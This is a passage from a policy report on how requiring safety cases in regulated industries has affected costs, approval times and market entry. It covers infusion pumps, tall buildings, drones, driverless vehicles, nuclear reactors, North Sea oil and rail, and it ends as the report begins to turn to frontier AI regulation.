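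Europe has since tightened its rules through the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Companies have complained of long delays, mainly because too few certification bodies were available to review their products. The regulation does not require a safety case, and a shortage of reviewers can delay products whatever form the evidence takes. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that until 2026 the claim that these delays reduced innovation rested largely on what companies reported. A model published that year estimates that three more years of patent protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 per cent. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but a longer review does leave less time to sell a device under patent, because the patent runs from the day the company files for it.

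### Why the FDA wanted safety cases for infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients to a patient at a controlled rate. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) records about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps between 2005 and 2009. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period, 14 of them in the most serious category. O'Reilly (2010), in *Infusion pumps targeted for tighter FDA scrutiny*, gives 710 deaths over five years, while Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) gives "more than 500". Both figures count deaths that someone associated with a pump, and the pump may not have caused all of them.

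Many of the problems came from poor design. A software fault called "key bounce" made one pump occasionally register one zero as two, which would turn a dose of 10 into 100. Other pumps did not make clear whether a nurse should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. The FDA had dealt with such faults one at a time, and similar ones kept appearing in other makers' pumps.

In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance asking for much more information about how manufacturers had designed their pumps and reduced the risks. The final version, published in December 2014, recommended that manufacturers present their evidence as a safety case. According to the Federal Register (2014), the FDA adopted most of the recommendations it had received in comments on the draft. The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014) reports that the expectation for clinical studies was weakened, so that manufacturers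 would not always have to carry them out.

### What a pump's safety case must argue

The FDA's final guidance divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The main claim is that the pump adequately addresses the hazards of its intended use in the setting where people will use it. A pump for home use therefore needs a different argument from one for a hospital ward.

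The manufacturer has to address four general hazards:

- the pump delivers the right drug at the wrong rate or dose, or to the wrong place;
- the patient gets the wrong drug;
- the patient comes into contact with a harmful substance or organism;
- the pump injures someone, for example with an electric shock or an air bubble in the blood.

The manufacturer must then look for causes of these hazards in the pump's software, hardware, power supply, surroundings and use. For key bounce, for example, it might claim that the pump always registers the number a nurse enters. It could argue that the software ignores a second signal from the same key within a fraction of a second, and support this with tests on worn keypads. The guidance also recommends a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete, and the Nimrod safety case would probably have failed on this point.

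The FDA advises manufacturers to write the safety case while they develop the pump, because changing a finished design costs more. FDA reviewers also compare the arguments with reports from pumps already in use, which should make it harder for manufacturers to rely on optimistic assumptions.

In 2010 the FDA said it intended to turn the draft guidance into a regulation that manufacturers of new and existing pumps would have to follow, but the final version contains only non-binding recommendations and allows other approaches. Manufacturers still need clearance to sell a pump, however, so a company that leaves out the safety case has to convince the same reviewers in some other way.

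### The cost of a pump's safety case

Before asking for safety cases, the FDA had to estimate how much work they would involve. Its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) puts this at 112 hours per case. Two groups that commented on the proposal thought this estimate was far too low. The table converts each estimate to dollars at the FDA's rate of $65 an hour. Where a comment gave only months, the table counts a month of work as 160 hours.

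| Estimate | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | 112 | $7,280 |
| Commenter's figure for an experienced manufacturer | 560 | $36,400 |
| Average in an informal survey of manufacturers | about 2,050 | about $133,000 |
| Highest answer in that survey | about 5,760 | about $374,000 |

Much of the gap comes from different ideas of what counts as a new cost. The FDA left out the work of finding and reducing hazards because other rules already required it, while the manufacturers seem to have included at least some of it. The FDA's approach is correct if companies were already doing this work properly, but the recalls suggest that some were not. For those companies, part of the larger figure was a real cost of the new policy, and that part probably paid for the work that improved safety most.

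Even the highest estimate is less than 2 per cent of the $24 million that companies reported spending, on average, to get a Class II device through the FDA. Dealing with the FDA costs on average about $51 million more for a Class III device than for a Class II device, and that difference is hundreds of times the average cost of a pump's safety case. This is an important reason not to apply Rogers's results directly to safety cases. A safety case of this kind should have a much smaller effect on innovation, unless it also adds a long wait or forces expensive design changes.

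The safety case requirement could still discourage small improvements. The FDA expected most changes to a pump to require a new clearance, and it asked for a full safety case for any modified pump that did not already have one. A manufacturer correcting a minor fault in an old pump might have to write a case for the entire device. Some companies may have put off useful repairs, though nobody seems to have measured this.

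### Did the pump policy work?

No published study seems to compare pump clearances, review times or recalls before and after the FDA began asking for safety cases. The agency forecast that it would review them without extra staff and within its normal time limits. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* lists the final guidance among its accomplishments, which is evidence that the FDA completed the policy, but not that the policy made pumps safer.

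A good study would be feasible, because Rogers has already assembled most of the necessary records, including submission and clearance dates, companies and reports of harm. The study could compare infusion pumps with other Class II devices that contain complex software but did not need a safety case. If clearances of pumps fell or took longer after 2010 while those of the other devices did not, the new requirements would be a likely cause.

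It would still be hard to isolate the effect of safety cases. The FDA tried safety cases on pumps before it issued the final guidance, so they may have had an effect well before 2014. In 2010 it also offered to check manufacturers' software and warned that it might inspect a factory before clearing a pump. The publicity may also have led hospitals to report more problems, which could make pumps look more dangerous even as they became safer.

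### Health software in England

England requires safety cases for health software through two national standards. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 to the hospital or other provider that uses it. Both require a record of hazards, a safety case and a qualified clinician who takes responsibility for the safety work. The company argues that the product is safe as designed, and the provider argues that it is safe with its own staff, patients and computer systems.

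Neither standard makes a company wait for a regulator to accept its safety case, so the English system resembles the British chemical rules of 1984 more than the offshore regime. It can still slow the spread of a new product, because a supplier can use the same safety case for every customer but each healthcare provider has to write its own. If fifty hospitals buy the same program, each may have to repeat much of the same analysis, and small hospitals have fewer specialists to do it.

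The standards also cover AI. In its 2025 guidance on tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, NHS England told providers to apply both standards. The division of work makes sense for such tools because a supplier can test how often its software makes mistakes, but only the provider knows whether its doctors have time to check the notes.

In 2012 the Health Foundation, a British charity, published a review of safety cases in six industries, including defence and rail, to see what healthcare could learn from them. The review mainly covered how those industries used safety cases, so it cannot supply the missing evidence on cost, delay or accidents. Researchers could gather that evidence under the English standards, because hospitals adopt the same software at different times. They could compare how long each hospital took to write its safety case, how much it spent and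 how many faults it found before patients were exposed to them.

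## Approval times for tall buildings, drones, self-driving vehicles and nuclear reactors

Regulators publish dates and waiting times for tall buildings in England and for nuclear reactor designs, so delays can be measured without relying on companies' recollections. Applications for tall buildings took far longer than the law intended, mainly because the regulator could not keep up with them. Reactor designs take about five years to assess, but other obstacles have usually mattered more to whether companies build them. Drones and self-driving vehicles got new rules in 2025 and 2026, and there seem to be no published approval times under them yet.

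### Tall buildings in England

A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, and Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022. Most of the buildings it covers contain homes and are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. Whoever is responsible for an occupied building must assess the risks of fire and structural collapse, and explain in a safety case report how they manage those risks. The Building Safety Regulator can ask for the report and judge it, but people already live in the building, so the review doesn't delay any project.

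A developer must get the regulator's approval of the design, at a stage called Gateway 2, before starting work on a new tower or altering an existing one. The delays that Parliament investigated happened at this stage, not in the review of safety cases. Gateway 2 is still relevant to safety-case regimes because the application serves a similar purpose. The developer has to show, from the detailed design, the fire strategy and the plans for controlling construction, that the building will meet the regulations.

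Gateway 2 began in October 2023. Gayne, a journalist at *Building* magazine, reports that approval was meant to take 12 weeks but that people in the industry cited delays of up to a year. In July 2025 Judith Hackitt, whose review after the fire led to the Act, told a House of Lords committee that about 30,000 homes were waiting at Gateway 2. Propertymark's *Building Safety Regulator told to tackle delays* (2025) reports that she called the implementation "clunky".

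In its report that December, the committee welcomed the closer scrutiny of buildings but called the delays "unacceptable" and warned that the government might miss its target of 1.5 million new homes by 2029 (Specification Online, *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee*, 2025). Repairs were also delayed, so some residents spent longer in buildings with dangerous cladding, just as slow approval of safer trains had kept the old slam-door trains in service longer.

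In August 2025 the regulator set up an Innovation Unit, a team dedicated to new buildings. Over the following year the median approval time fell from 43 weeks to 22, and the approval rate rose from 39 to 91 per cent, according to Fire Safety Matters' *Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%* (2026). FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors, gives figures for all types of work between 11 May and 1 August 2026. The last column of the table counts invalid and withdrawn applications as failures.

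| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time to approval | Invalid or withdrawn | Approved, as a share of all closed applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | 45 | 91% | 22 weeks | 15 | 68% |
| Repair of dangerous buildings | 110 | 85% | 34 weeks | 19 | about 73% |
| Hospitals | 19 | 84% | 24 weeks | 9 | 57% |
| Other work on existing buildings | 166 | 77% | 32 weeks | 257 | 30% |
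| Total | 340 | 82% | – | 300 | 44% |

The official approval rate of 82 per cent therefore covers only applications that reached a decision. More than half of all applications the regulator closed did not succeed. If the clock restarts when an applicant reapplies, the median times also understate how long some applicants waited.

Applications for ordinary work on existing buildings failed most often. Developers of new towers may apply repeatedly and learn what the regulator wants, but the owner of a single block may apply only once. This fits the prediction that small companies are burdened most when learning the requirements takes the same effort whatever a company's size, although owners may also prepare less carefully for small jobs.

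### Why the buildings waited

A simple calculation shows how a queue produced most of the delay. At the start of May 2026 the regulator had 1,367 live applications. In the previous twelve weeks it had received 740 and closed 621, according to the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026). At that rate an application would spend, on average, about

1,367 ÷ (621 ÷ 12) = 26 weeks

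in the system. To keep the average to 12 weeks while 740 arrived every 12 weeks, the regulator could have had only about 740 live applications at a time. It had almost twice as many, and the number was growing by about ten a week. Longer applications make such a queue worse, because each takes more of a reviewer's time, but more reviewers could shorten it without any change to what developers must prove.

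The reforms support this explanation, because new buildings got approval in about half the time even though developers still needed it before construction. The regulator also began sending batches of refurbishment applications to outside engineering firms. Construction Management's *Building Safety Regulator reports strong Gateway 2 approval numbers* (2026) gives a median of 11 weeks for the first 82 decisions made this way. The median for all such cases will probably be longer, because the regulator had sent out 758 and the easiest ones tend to finish first.

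Clearing a backlog also distorts the statistics, because every old case that is approved raises the median for that period. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the regulator cut its old new-build cases from 91 to 3 (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). The median for repairs rose from 36 to 46 weeks in the spring of 2026, according to the roofing contractors' federation (NFRC, 2026), perhaps partly for this reason. It had fallen to 34 weeks by August.

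Applicants caused some of the delay. The regulator blames many of the invalid applications on missing information about the design, fire strategy or construction controls. But more than two years after the system began, nearly half of all closed applications are invalid or withdrawn, so the regulator has probably not made its requirements clear enough either.

The higher approval rate is harder to interpret than the shorter wait. Developers may have written better applications, or reviewers may have helped them more. The regulator also had a target of approving at least 65 per cent of applications in 2026, which could tempt reviewers to accept weaker designs. The published figures cannot show whether the buildings approved now are as safe as those approved before.

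Factors other than approval also held up construction. In the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data*, 24,689 homes approved at Gateway 2 were under construction, and work had not started on another 24,833 approved homes. Some developers had presumably only just received approval, but others may have been short of money or buyers.

### Drones

Until April 2025, a British company that wanted to fly drones in ways too risky for the standard rules had to send the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) an Operating Safety Case and wait for authorisation. In it, the company described its procedures, its aircraft and the risks of the planned flights, and argued that it could control those risks. *UK SORA and Regulatory Services*, a guide from the drone dealer heliguy, describes these safety cases as bespoke documents with no standard structure, which relied heavily on the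 operator's judgement and varied widely in quality.

On 23 April 2025 the CAA replaced them with a standard method, UK SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). The CAA's *New online application process* describes an online tool into which the operator enters the details of a proposed flight. The tool helps to calculate the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, assigns an overall risk level and identifies the safety objectives that apply at that level. The operator must then provide evidence that it meets those objectives. A drone inspecting a power line in open country would generally face less demanding objectives than the same drone flying over a town.

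The operator still has to make an argument with evidence, but it no longer has to work out what the argument should cover. If unclear criteria caused much of the delay under the old system, approvals should now be faster. The CAA said it expected this in *UK Civil Aviation Authority launches UK SORA* (2025). Nobody seems to have published approval times from before and after the change, so this prediction remains untested.

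Applications under the new method, UK SORA, carry higher fees than the old safety cases did, according to heliguy's *UK CAA releases 2025/26 Scheme of Charges for drone operators*. Even a ready-made authorisation for common types of flight rose from £234 to £500 a year. sUAS News' opinion article *Has UK SORA Made Drone Safety Better* (2026) argues that the system could reward operators who can afford consultants and repeated submissions. It treats the CAA's offer of webinars and support calls as a sign that the process is too complicated. That may be right, and a standard method can require more evidence even if it makes the argument easier to structure. But the article appeared only a year after the change, when many operators were still learning the method.

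### Self-driving vehicles

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. A manufacturer must have a safety management system and use a safety case to show that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In the negotiating record published by GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests. A car could pass every fixed test and still be dangerous, because a test track can reproduce only a few of the situations the car will meet on the road.

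The global rules for driverless vehicles took roughly ten years to finalise, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Some driverless cars could still operate in the meantime, because individual countries and American states could set their own conditions. The technology was also late. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that widespread automated driving had not arrived as predicted a decade earlier.

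National rules for self-driving vehicles vary in how much they require. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation, based on safety principles that must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to later regulations. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, while states set the conditions for driverless testing and services.

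Developers do not seem to have published what their safety cases cost. The carmakers' international association welcomed the UN's work. Common rules could save money even if each safety case is expensive, because a manufacturer could reuse most of the evidence in other countries. But the rules set no single performance threshold, so the first applicants will not know how much evidence is enough. If the pattern Stern found in medical devices holds here, those applicants will wait longest, and approvals will speed up once regulators publish what they accepted.

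### British nuclear design assessment

A company that wants to sell reactors in Britain can ask the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators to assess its design before anyone has chosen a site. This Generic Design Assessment is voluntary, but a company that skips it risks discovering a problem after it has committed money to a site. Construction still requires a site licence after ONR accepts the design.

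The dates in the table come from ONR's guidance and its list of *Active assessments*, and the costs come from ONR's (2022) reply to a freedom-of-information request.

| Reactor design | Assessment | Cost of ONR's work |
|---|---|---|
| EPR (French) | 2007 to 2012 | £31.0 million |
| AP1000 (American) | 2007 to 2017, with a pause of several years | £34.5 million |
| ABWR (Japanese) | 2013 to 2017 | £34.0 million |
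| HPR1000 (Chinese) | January 2017 to February 2022 | £41.9 million |
| Rolls-Royce small modular reactor | April 2022 to December 2026 (expected) | No figure |

The costs leave out the environmental regulators and the applicants' own work, which was probably much more expensive.

Assessing a reactor design in less than five years might not have produced a power station sooner. ONR accepted the AP1000, the ABWR and the HPR1000, but nobody has built any of them in Britain, mainly for financial and political reasons. The Rolls-Royce assessment has slipped only slightly, from the 53 months outlined in the government's *New nuclear power stations* (2022) to the 57 that ONR later expected. Investors will not make a final decision on the first British units until 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026). The assessment is due to end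 at least two years earlier.

Regulation can also lead to design changes that make a project more expensive and slower to build. In 2025 the government asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton to propose radical reforms. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) argues that regulators and companies use ALARP to demand ever lower risk, even when the benefit is negligible.

His clearest example is a benchmark for the radiation that a member of the public may receive from a nuclear site in normal operation. Below it, inspectors stop pressing for improvement. The regulator started from a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, which British policy treats as broadly acceptable, and assumed that each sievert of radiation adds 5 per cent to the risk of a fatal cancer:

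0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, 135 times the benchmark of 0.02, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. One transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Fingleton found that companies treat the benchmark as a target they must reach, although its defenders say it only guides inspectors. The regulator also lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though its estimates of the risk had hardly changed, so companies that had reduced doses further than necessary had in effect raised the standard for everyone.

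The ratchet also affects buildings and equipment. The French version of the EPR has two separate systems for controlling and protecting the reactor. British requirements added a third, analogue system at Hinkley Point C, the first British power station to use the design. This system needed 76 extra equipment cabinets in each of the two units and, together with stricter air-conditioning rules, added two floors to the buildings that housed it. Designing it took over a decade, and the changes added hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost. Fingleton does not estimate how much the third system reduces the chance of an accident, so this example doesn't show whether the money was wasted.

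The dispute over the ABWR's fuel pool was closer to pure delay. Some inspectors objected to the design because another British power station allowed much lower lifts, although that reactor was fundamentally different. They suggested alternatives, one of which required a ramp structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the argument took significant time and money.

Fingleton also found a rare example of a company forgoing an innovation because it expected the regulator to object. The company told the taskforce that it had not adopted modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, because it thought the regulator would dislike changes to an existing design, but the regulator said nobody had asked. Companies that do challenge requirements sometimes succeed. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months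 by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility.

### Was the taskforce right about excessive caution?

The taskforce was asked to find radical reforms, and it did not publish the evidence behind its case studies, partly to let people speak openly. Its examples were probably among the worst. They show that excessive caution exists, but not how much of the cost of British nuclear power it explains. Fingleton himself also blames planning law, environmental assessments, slow ministers and companies with little financial incentive to save money. He notes that nuclear projects in Finland, France and the United States also had huge overruns. American nuclear regulation is mainly prescriptive, so a country can have expensive and late reactors without a British-style safety-case regime.

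Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new nuclear power station, argues in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that nuclear regulation is generally proportionate and accuses politicians of undermining important safeguards.

The regulator was more receptive. When the taskforce published its interim report, ONR (2025) emphasised the report's praise for Britain's goal-based rules and their adaptability. After the final report, ONR said it was ready to cut unnecessary burdens while keeping rigorous safety standards. Its chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, told S&P Global that there was "real urgency" for regulators to give companies more certainty. ONR's agreement makes the criticism more credible, although a regulator has little to gain from opposing a review that the prime minister supports.

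The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to Parliament's timetable, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* (2026). Fingleton wanted regulators to decide on new designs within two years and license them within another year, largely by relying on reviews by trusted foreign regulators. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more useful to the people who run the plant, because many had become so complex that readers could no longer see what mattered.

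### Reviewers, criteria and the order of approvals

The law allowed 12 weeks for approving a new tall building, but the median one in mid-2025 took 43. If a competent review needs about 12 weeks, the requirement itself accounts for a little over a quarter of the wait, and the queue and poor applications account for the rest. This rough estimate leaves out the time developers spent preparing their applications, so the requirement's share of the total delay is larger.

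No similar estimate is possible for reactors, where a shortage of reviewers affects both the quality and speed of decisions. Fingleton reports that several regulators pay too little to attract enough experienced specialists, and that inexperienced staff tend to be overcautious. Hiring many junior reviewers might therefore shorten a queue but lead to more demands like the one for the 230-metre ramp.

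Regulators can also hire outside reviewers. The Building Safety Regulator has done so, and FlightGlobal reports that the CAA has approved the engineering consultancy AtkinsRéalis to assess whether drones are fit to fly. But Fingleton thinks that heavy outsourcing in the nuclear sector has sustained consultancies that profit from complexity and has weakened regulators' own scrutiny. Outside firms are probably more useful for checking familiar designs against clear requirements than for deciding whether something new is safe enough.

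Clearer criteria should help wherever applicants have to guess what regulators will accept. Inspectors of the ABWR, like the railway panels that approved new trains, had no settled way to decide which earlier practice was relevant. The drone regulator has done the most to remove this uncertainty, while the UN deliberately leaves vehicle manufacturers to work out what evidence is sufficient under its rules. A set method suits drones because many operators make similar flights, but it could force driverless-car companies to gather evidence that does not fit their technology.

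How much a slow review delays a project depends on when the approval is required. Construction cannot start until Gateway 2 is approved, so almost every extra week of review delays the building by a week. A reactor assessment can overlap with finding a site and raising money. The safety case for an occupied tower causes no delay, and neither did those for existing North Sea platforms in the 1990s.

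## Market entry and concentration under safety-case regimes

The number of companies holding licences in the British North Sea nearly doubled between 2001 and about 2006, by which time safety cases had been compulsory for over a decade. Newcomers later controlled almost half of production. The requirement did not close the industry to new firms. It may still have kept some out, but most of the evidence is counts of firms, which cannot show how many were deterred. The evidence is thinner for railways, and thinner still for infusion pumps.

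### What counts of firms can measure

Economists usually look at the number of firms in a market, the share held by the largest few, and the rates at which firms enter and leave. These measures don't always move together. If fifty small firms enter an industry and sell almost nothing, the number of firms rises sharply but the largest firms' share barely changes.

A count of firms also leaves out those that decided not to enter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 50 firms, and that five enter and five leave each year. Without a safety-case requirement, eight might have entered and eight might have left each year, because the extra competition would have driven out weaker firms. The industry would have 50 firms either way, even though the requirement deterred three entrants a year. A stable count is therefore compatible with deterrence, and so is a rising one, because it might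 have risen faster without the requirement.

The number of offshore licence holders can grow quickly without many more companies having to write safety cases, so it also matters which companies one counts. Several companies usually share a licence. One of them runs the field as its operator, and the others can take part without writing a safety case. Norwegian Petroleum's *Number and diversity of companies* describes how, in Norway, such groups let less experienced companies build up expertise. A company that only explores can hire a mobile rig, whose owner is then the duty holder.

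### Companies in the North Sea

The available counts measure several different things:

| Date | Companies counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Companies awarded licences as operator in one licensing round | 31 |
| 1995 | Duty holders | More than 24 |
| 2001 | Licence holders | 77 |
| About 2006 | Licence holders | 143 |
| 2015 to 2018 | Duty holders that moved to the 2015 rules | 72 |
| 2019 | Companies that had entered since 2008 and were still active | 72 |

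Only the figures for 2001 and 2006 are directly comparable, and both date from after the rules began, so they cannot show whether fewer companies entered after 1992 than before. A researcher could find out by using licence and installation records to list the operator of every platform in each year from the mid-1980s.

Small companies were already entering the market before safety cases became mandatory. Hansard (1985) records that three of the 31 companies awarded licences as operators that year had not been operators before, and that small companies had generally done well.

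Hart Energy's *North Sea Squeeze*, citing the advisory firm Hannon Westwood, reports that the number of licence holders rose by 86 per cent between 2001 and 2006. But the industry remained highly concentrated. The twelve largest companies held about 84 per cent of reserves, and 87 companies had no production. Hannon Westwood expected about 50 of these to disappear, probably within a few years.

Later entrants often did not last either. The trade magazine Offshore (2019) reports that 170 companies had entered since 2008, about fifteen a year, and that 98 of them had since left. These exits are not good evidence about safety cases, because the companies may have failed, merged or sold their licences, and the oil price had fallen sharply in 2014.

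By 2019, companies that had entered since 2008 controlled 46 per cent of production and expected to pay for about 70 per cent of the exploration wells planned for the next two years. Large companies were selling fields to these newcomers, which counts against the prediction that small operators would sell to larger ones. However, some newcomers were probably large or had wealthy backers. Buyers of an old platform can also presumably reuse much of its safety case, so buying a platform may be a cheaper way to enter than building one.

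### Why new companies came after 2000

The government had campaigned to attract small companies. It released large areas for exploration and made it harder for existing companies to leave their licences unused. A large company could previously hold an area for up to 40 years with little challenge. Under the new policy, it might have to bring in another investor or give the area up after as little as three years without activity. By about 2006 the government had listed 447 blocks, parts of blocks and discoveries as "fallow".

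Norway had a similar influx. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Players on the NCS* reports that large companies dominated Norwegian waters until 2000, when new measures began to admit other kinds of company. Many of the newcomers wanted smaller deposits than the big international companies did. Norway also had what Hopkins considers essentially a safety-case regime. In both countries, the number of companies rose when licensing policy changed and the fields aged, while companies still had to make a safety case or something close to it. The comparison does not show how many companies would have entered without that requirement.

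Hannon Westwood thought there were plenty of promising places to drill, but too little money, too few rigs and too few proven reserves for so many small companies. An average well cost $16 million, far more than the roughly £470,000 companies spent on the safety case for an existing installation in the 1990s. But changing an old platform could cost much more than its safety case, and the firm was describing companies that had already entered the market.

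Operators also had to show that they could pay for oil pollution. Kemp and Acheampong describe an industry agreement under which an operator accepts liability of up to $250 million per incident. This liability may be a bigger obstacle for a small company than writing a safety case, even if insurers cover much of it.

### Hiring a duty holder

A company can own a platform and pay a contractor to be its duty holder, which means the contractor runs the platform and takes responsibility for the safety case while the owner keeps the licence. The engineering company Petrofac introduced this arrangement in 1997 for the Northern Producer, a floating production installation. According to Petrofac (2017), companies buying platforms from the majors often have few staff and need an experienced duty holder. It cites Anasuria Operating Company, which won approval to operate in British waters with Petrofac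 taking on much of the operator's work.

Petrofac's *Managed solutions* advertises that the company has helped establish nine new operators, is duty holder for 12 installations worldwide, and has cut clients' operating costs by 20 to 30 per cent. Petrofac has an interest in presenting these savings favourably, but the arrangement has lasted, so some owners evidently find it cheaper or easier than building their own team. A contractor with several platforms can spread the fixed cost of specialists and methods across them, as a large operator does. The owner must still pay for analysis and repairs specific to its platform.

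Separating ownership from responsibility may also lead the owner to neglect safety. In 2004 the Health and Safety Commission proposed that if HSE was not satisfied with the company appointed as operator, the duty should revert to the licence holders. CMS Law-Now's *Proposed Changes to the Safety Case Regulations* (2004) explains that all of them would be jointly liable, however small their shares. They would also have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the operator did its job, and a contract could not protect them from the consequences of a criminal offence. Such a rule gives owners a reason to choose a competent contractor but makes a small stake in a field riskier.

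The Commission also considered requiring the field operator to write the safety case even where a contractor ran the platform. This requirement would have removed much of the benefit for small companies. Contractors were still acting as duty holders in 2017, so the rules that followed did not end the practice.

In practice, the regulator has held contractors to account. HSE issued a notice to Petrofac, not to the field's operator EnQuest, over Petrofac's assessment of the risk from welding fumes on the Kittiwake platform, according to The Press and Journal's *Petrofac warned over cancer causing fume risk in North Sea*. *Enforcement Notice No. 33/2019* (2019) found that Petrofac had failed to implement its policy on preventing major accidents while it was responsible for a well drilled from the rig Transocean Leader. Two notices cannot show whether platforms run by contractors are less safe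 than others. But if a few contractors run platforms for many small owners, a serious weakness at one contractor could affect several owners' platforms.

Consultants have been of limited help to small companies. HSE found in 1995 that most duty holders had hired contractors for their quantified risk assessments, usually because they lacked the expertise or staff. Many then moved the work in-house, because their own specialists understood the company better and could answer questions after the report was finished. HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* also reports that writing safety cases in-house kept costs down. A small company can therefore buy the analysis it needs, but may pay more than a company large enough to employ its own specialists. Companies with several installations also got most of the savings from reusing documents.

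Small firms could benefit more if the regulator accepted a generic design, because buyers would not each have to repeat the whole safety argument. British nuclear regulation works partly in this way, which makes it easier for companies to enter the market as reactor builders. It also makes entry harder for reactor designers, one of which has had to pay more than £30 million for the regulator's assessment.

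### Train companies

When Britain replaced the rail safety case in 2006, the Department for Transport counted 34 passenger train companies and 11 freight companies. The number of passenger companies is a poor measure of entry because it depends mainly on how many franchises the government awards. The numbers of freight companies and open-access operators, which run passenger trains without a franchise, are better measures.

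Some of these companies entered under the safety-case rules. Hull Trains began an open-access service in 2000, and GB Railfreight ran its first trains in 2001. Grand Central began an open-access service between Sunderland and London in December 2007, after the rules changed. Entry was therefore possible under both sets of rules, but these examples do not show that it became easier.

The change saved a new train company little money. The department put the cost of a new safety case at £70,000 to £120,000 and expected the new safety certificate to cost 70 per cent as much, a saving of £21,000 to £36,000. It assumed in its calculations that no new main-line train company would enter over the next ten years. Grand Central soon did, but access to the track had been a more serious obstacle for it than paperwork. An open-access operator needs the rail regulator's permission to use the track, and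 GNER, which held the main franchise on the route, challenged Grand Central's permission in court and lost.

Counting rail companies may also miss the most important competition in freight. The department noted that a few companies dominated rail freight but competed with other forms of transport that did not bear the same costs. If safety rules made rail freight more expensive, customers might move their goods to lorries without any rail company entering or leaving the market.

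Exemptions protected many of the smallest operators. Of the 148 heritage railways, 18 had a safety case and the other 130 were exempt. An exemption cost about £3,500, while the safety management system required from 2006 cost about £21,000 to set up. Existing heritage railways would no longer have to renew their exemptions, so the department expected the change to cost them little overall. But a new heritage railway that would have qualified for an exemption probably faced a higher initial cost after the safety-case requirement ended.

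Heritage railways also had trouble sharing expertise. A large one could lend its safety specialist to smaller ones, but the specialist would need professional insurance. The department roughly estimated that this would cost £10,000 to £15,000 a year for someone earning £100,000 from such work. Insurers often charge a minimum premium, so occasional help might not be worth the cost.

### Makers of infusion pumps

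Changes in market share after 2010, when the FDA first proposed safety cases for infusion pumps, would be hard to use as evidence of an effect on concentration because recalls and mergers changed the market in the same years. In 2010 the FDA ordered Baxter, a leading manufacturer, to recall its Colleague pumps, about 200,000 of which were in use in hospitals. Other manufacturers could gain those customers whether or not they had to write safety cases.

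Becton Dickinson bought the pump maker CareFusion in 2015 for about $12 billion, and ICU Medical bought Hospira's pump business in 2017. Regulation can encourage mergers if a larger company can spread the cost of compliance more widely. But manufacturers estimate that a pump's safety case costs about $133,000 on average, so saving on safety cases is unlikely to have been an important motive for deals of this size.

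A better measure would be how many companies applied to sell their first infusion pump each year, compared with first-time applicants for similar devices that did not need safety cases. Rogers used a similar measure for the devices the FDA reclassified.

### Did established companies favour the rules?

Established companies may welcome an expensive requirement if it keeps rivals out. Oil companies came to support the safety case. In 1995, most managers surveyed thought it had put Britain at the forefront of offshore safety law. In the 2019 survey, HSE found that companies thought the regime was still "fit for purpose". Both surveys covered only companies that had managed to comply, not firms that had stayed away.

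There is little sign that these companies wanted the safety case as a barrier to entry. Some in the industry had opposed compulsory acceptance, the part of the regime most likely to delay a newcomer. Large companies also wanted to sell their older fields, and they could expect better prices if more companies could buy them.

Operators also had a legitimate reason to care whether newcomers were competent. Under the pollution agreement, they guarantee one another's obligations, so if one company cannot pay, the others may have to. Kemp and Acheampong point out that liability alone may not make a company invest enough in safety if it could declare bankruptcy after an accident. The operator of Piper Alpha paid about £110 million in compensation, which many small companies could not have afforded. The regime may therefore do some good by deterring some companies from entering or staying in the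 market. One rig owner, for example, left the British market because it was unwilling to make its rig safer.

Until 2006, train companies had to comply with Network Rail's safety case, which gave it power over them. Network Rail objected when the government proposed to end this requirement. The European directive required companies to co-operate as equals instead. Network Rail did not compete with the train companies, so it had no obvious reason to keep newcomers out. It may have wanted to keep its influence, or believed that one company needed to co-ordinate safety on a shared network.

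## What the evidence implies for frontier AI

As of December 2026, the main frontier AI laws require developers to write safety frameworks, report on risks and, in Illinois, pay for an outside audit. None requires a developer to have a safety case accepted before releasing a model, though some members of the US Congress want the government to be able to block a release. The history of older industries suggests that writing safety cases would cost AI companies little compared with what they spend on development. Waiting for acceptance could cost them far more than it cost oil companies, because a new model may stay ahead of its rivals for only a few months.

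### What the law requires now

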